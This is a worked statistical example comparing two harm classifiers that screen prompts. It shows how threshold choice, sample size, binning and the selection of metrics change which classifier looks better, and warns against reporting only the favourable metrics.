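Suppose the operator wants to choose between two harm classifiers, A and B, and has a random sample of 20,000 labelled prompts, of which 200 (1%) are harmful.

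1. **Name the decision.** The operator reviews prompts scored above 0.01 because a missed harm costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. The evaluator records this threshold, along with the range from 0.005 to 0.02 in case the cost estimate is wrong.

2. **Choose the region and the groups.** The costliest errors are harmful prompts scored below 0.01, since the operator answers them without review. The evaluator also names groups whose errors a pooled metric could miss, such as prompts in less common languages.

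3. **Pick a primary metric and a proper score.** The primary metric is the extra cost of miscalibration at the threshold. In each bin, the evaluator compares the cost of the operator's action with the cost of the best action given the observed rate of harm. The proper score is the logarithmic score, which penalises understated harm heavily. The evaluator also reports net benefit, because a classifier that gives every prompt a 0.01 probability of harm has no calibration error and is useless.

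4. **Check the sample size.** The evaluator needs to know whether the rate of harm just below the threshold is above 0.01. At a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, detecting a true rate of 0.02 takes about 1,000 prompts in that region. If 3,900 of the 20,000 prompts fall there, the sample is large enough overall. But a language that makes up 5% of them has only 195 prompts there, with about four harmful ones expected. Getting 1,000 would take a random sample of about 100,000 prompts. It is cheaper to collect extra prompts in that language and score range.

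5. **Fix the bins before seeing results.** Suitable edges are 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. One edge is at the threshold, so no bin mixes prompts that the operator answers with prompts that the operator reviews. The evaluator also writes down which bin includes each edge and what counts as a pass. Here, a classifier passes if, in every bin below 0.01, the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate of harm is also below 0.01.

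6. **Report intervals and the calibration curve.** The evaluator gives an interval for each bin and for the difference between the classifiers, with the number of prompts and harmful prompts in each bin. The curve should have logarithmic axes, since scores below 0.01 would take up only a hundredth of an ordinary axis.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are three kinds of prompt and each classifier gives all prompts of a kind the same score:

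| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Harmful | Observed rate | A states | B states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16,000 | 32 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Doubtful | 3,900 | 78 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Openly harmful | 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A fails because the observed rate of harm in its bin from 0.003 to 0.01 is 2.0% (95% interval 1.6% to 2.5%). B passes because the only prompts it scores below 0.01 are the ordinary ones, whose rate of harm is 0.2% (0.14% to 0.28%).

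The evaluator can also show how much the results of a perfectly calibrated system would vary by chance. Lane describes consistency resampling, which resamples the stated probabilities and draws new outcomes from an assumed calibration curve. Using the diagonal as that curve simulates perfect calibration. If A were perfectly calibrated, its 3,900 doubtful prompts would usually include about 11 to 28 harmful ones, far fewer than the 78 in the sample.

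### How the choice of metric reverses the verdict

The two classifiers rank the prompts in the same order, so their AUROC is identical. The other results depend on the metric:

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0029 | 0.0059 | A |
| MCE | 0.015 | 0.030 | A |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.0029 | 0.0059 | A |
| Brier score | 0.00591 | 0.00604 | A |
| Logarithmic score | 0.0348 | 0.0347 | Nearly equal |
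| Utility calibration, in false alarms per prompt | 0.29 | 0.006 | B |
| Harmful prompts caught | 90 of 200 | 168 of 200 | B |
| Extra cost of miscalibration, in false alarms | 3,900 | 0 | B |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 10,900 | 7,000 | B |
| Net benefit | 0.0045 | 0.0065 | B |

An evaluator who favoured A could report only the first four rows and say that A's calibration error is half that of B. Every number would be correct, but the operator would miss 110 harmful prompts with A instead of 32 with B. Evaluators of error bars can also select favourable metrics, since in one benchmark nearly every recalibration improved some metrics and worsened others. Choosing the primary metric in advance prevents this. The evaluator can still report other metrics, but should say which ones were not planned.

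The difference in total cost is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 2,200 to 5,600 false alarms. The ordinary bootstrap works here because the difference is a sum of costs over prompts, but it is unreliable for a calibration error close to zero.

B is worse than A for operators with a threshold between 0.02 and 0.05, because it overstates the risk of doubtful prompts and leads them to review those prompts unnecessarily. At a threshold of 0.03, where a missed harm is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm, B's loss exceeds A's by the equivalent of 1,300 false alarms. Below 0.005 and above 0.05, A and B lead to the same actions. The operator in this example should prefer B, but a supplier with unknown users might reasonably prefer A, because cutoff calibration error covers all possible thresholds and is larger for B.

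The operator could also recalibrate A. Because both classifiers separate the three kinds of prompt equally well, changing A's 0.005 to 0.02 would make its decisions at least as good as B's at every threshold, and better between 0.02 and 0.05. The evaluator would have to fit this correction on one set of labelled prompts and test it on another.
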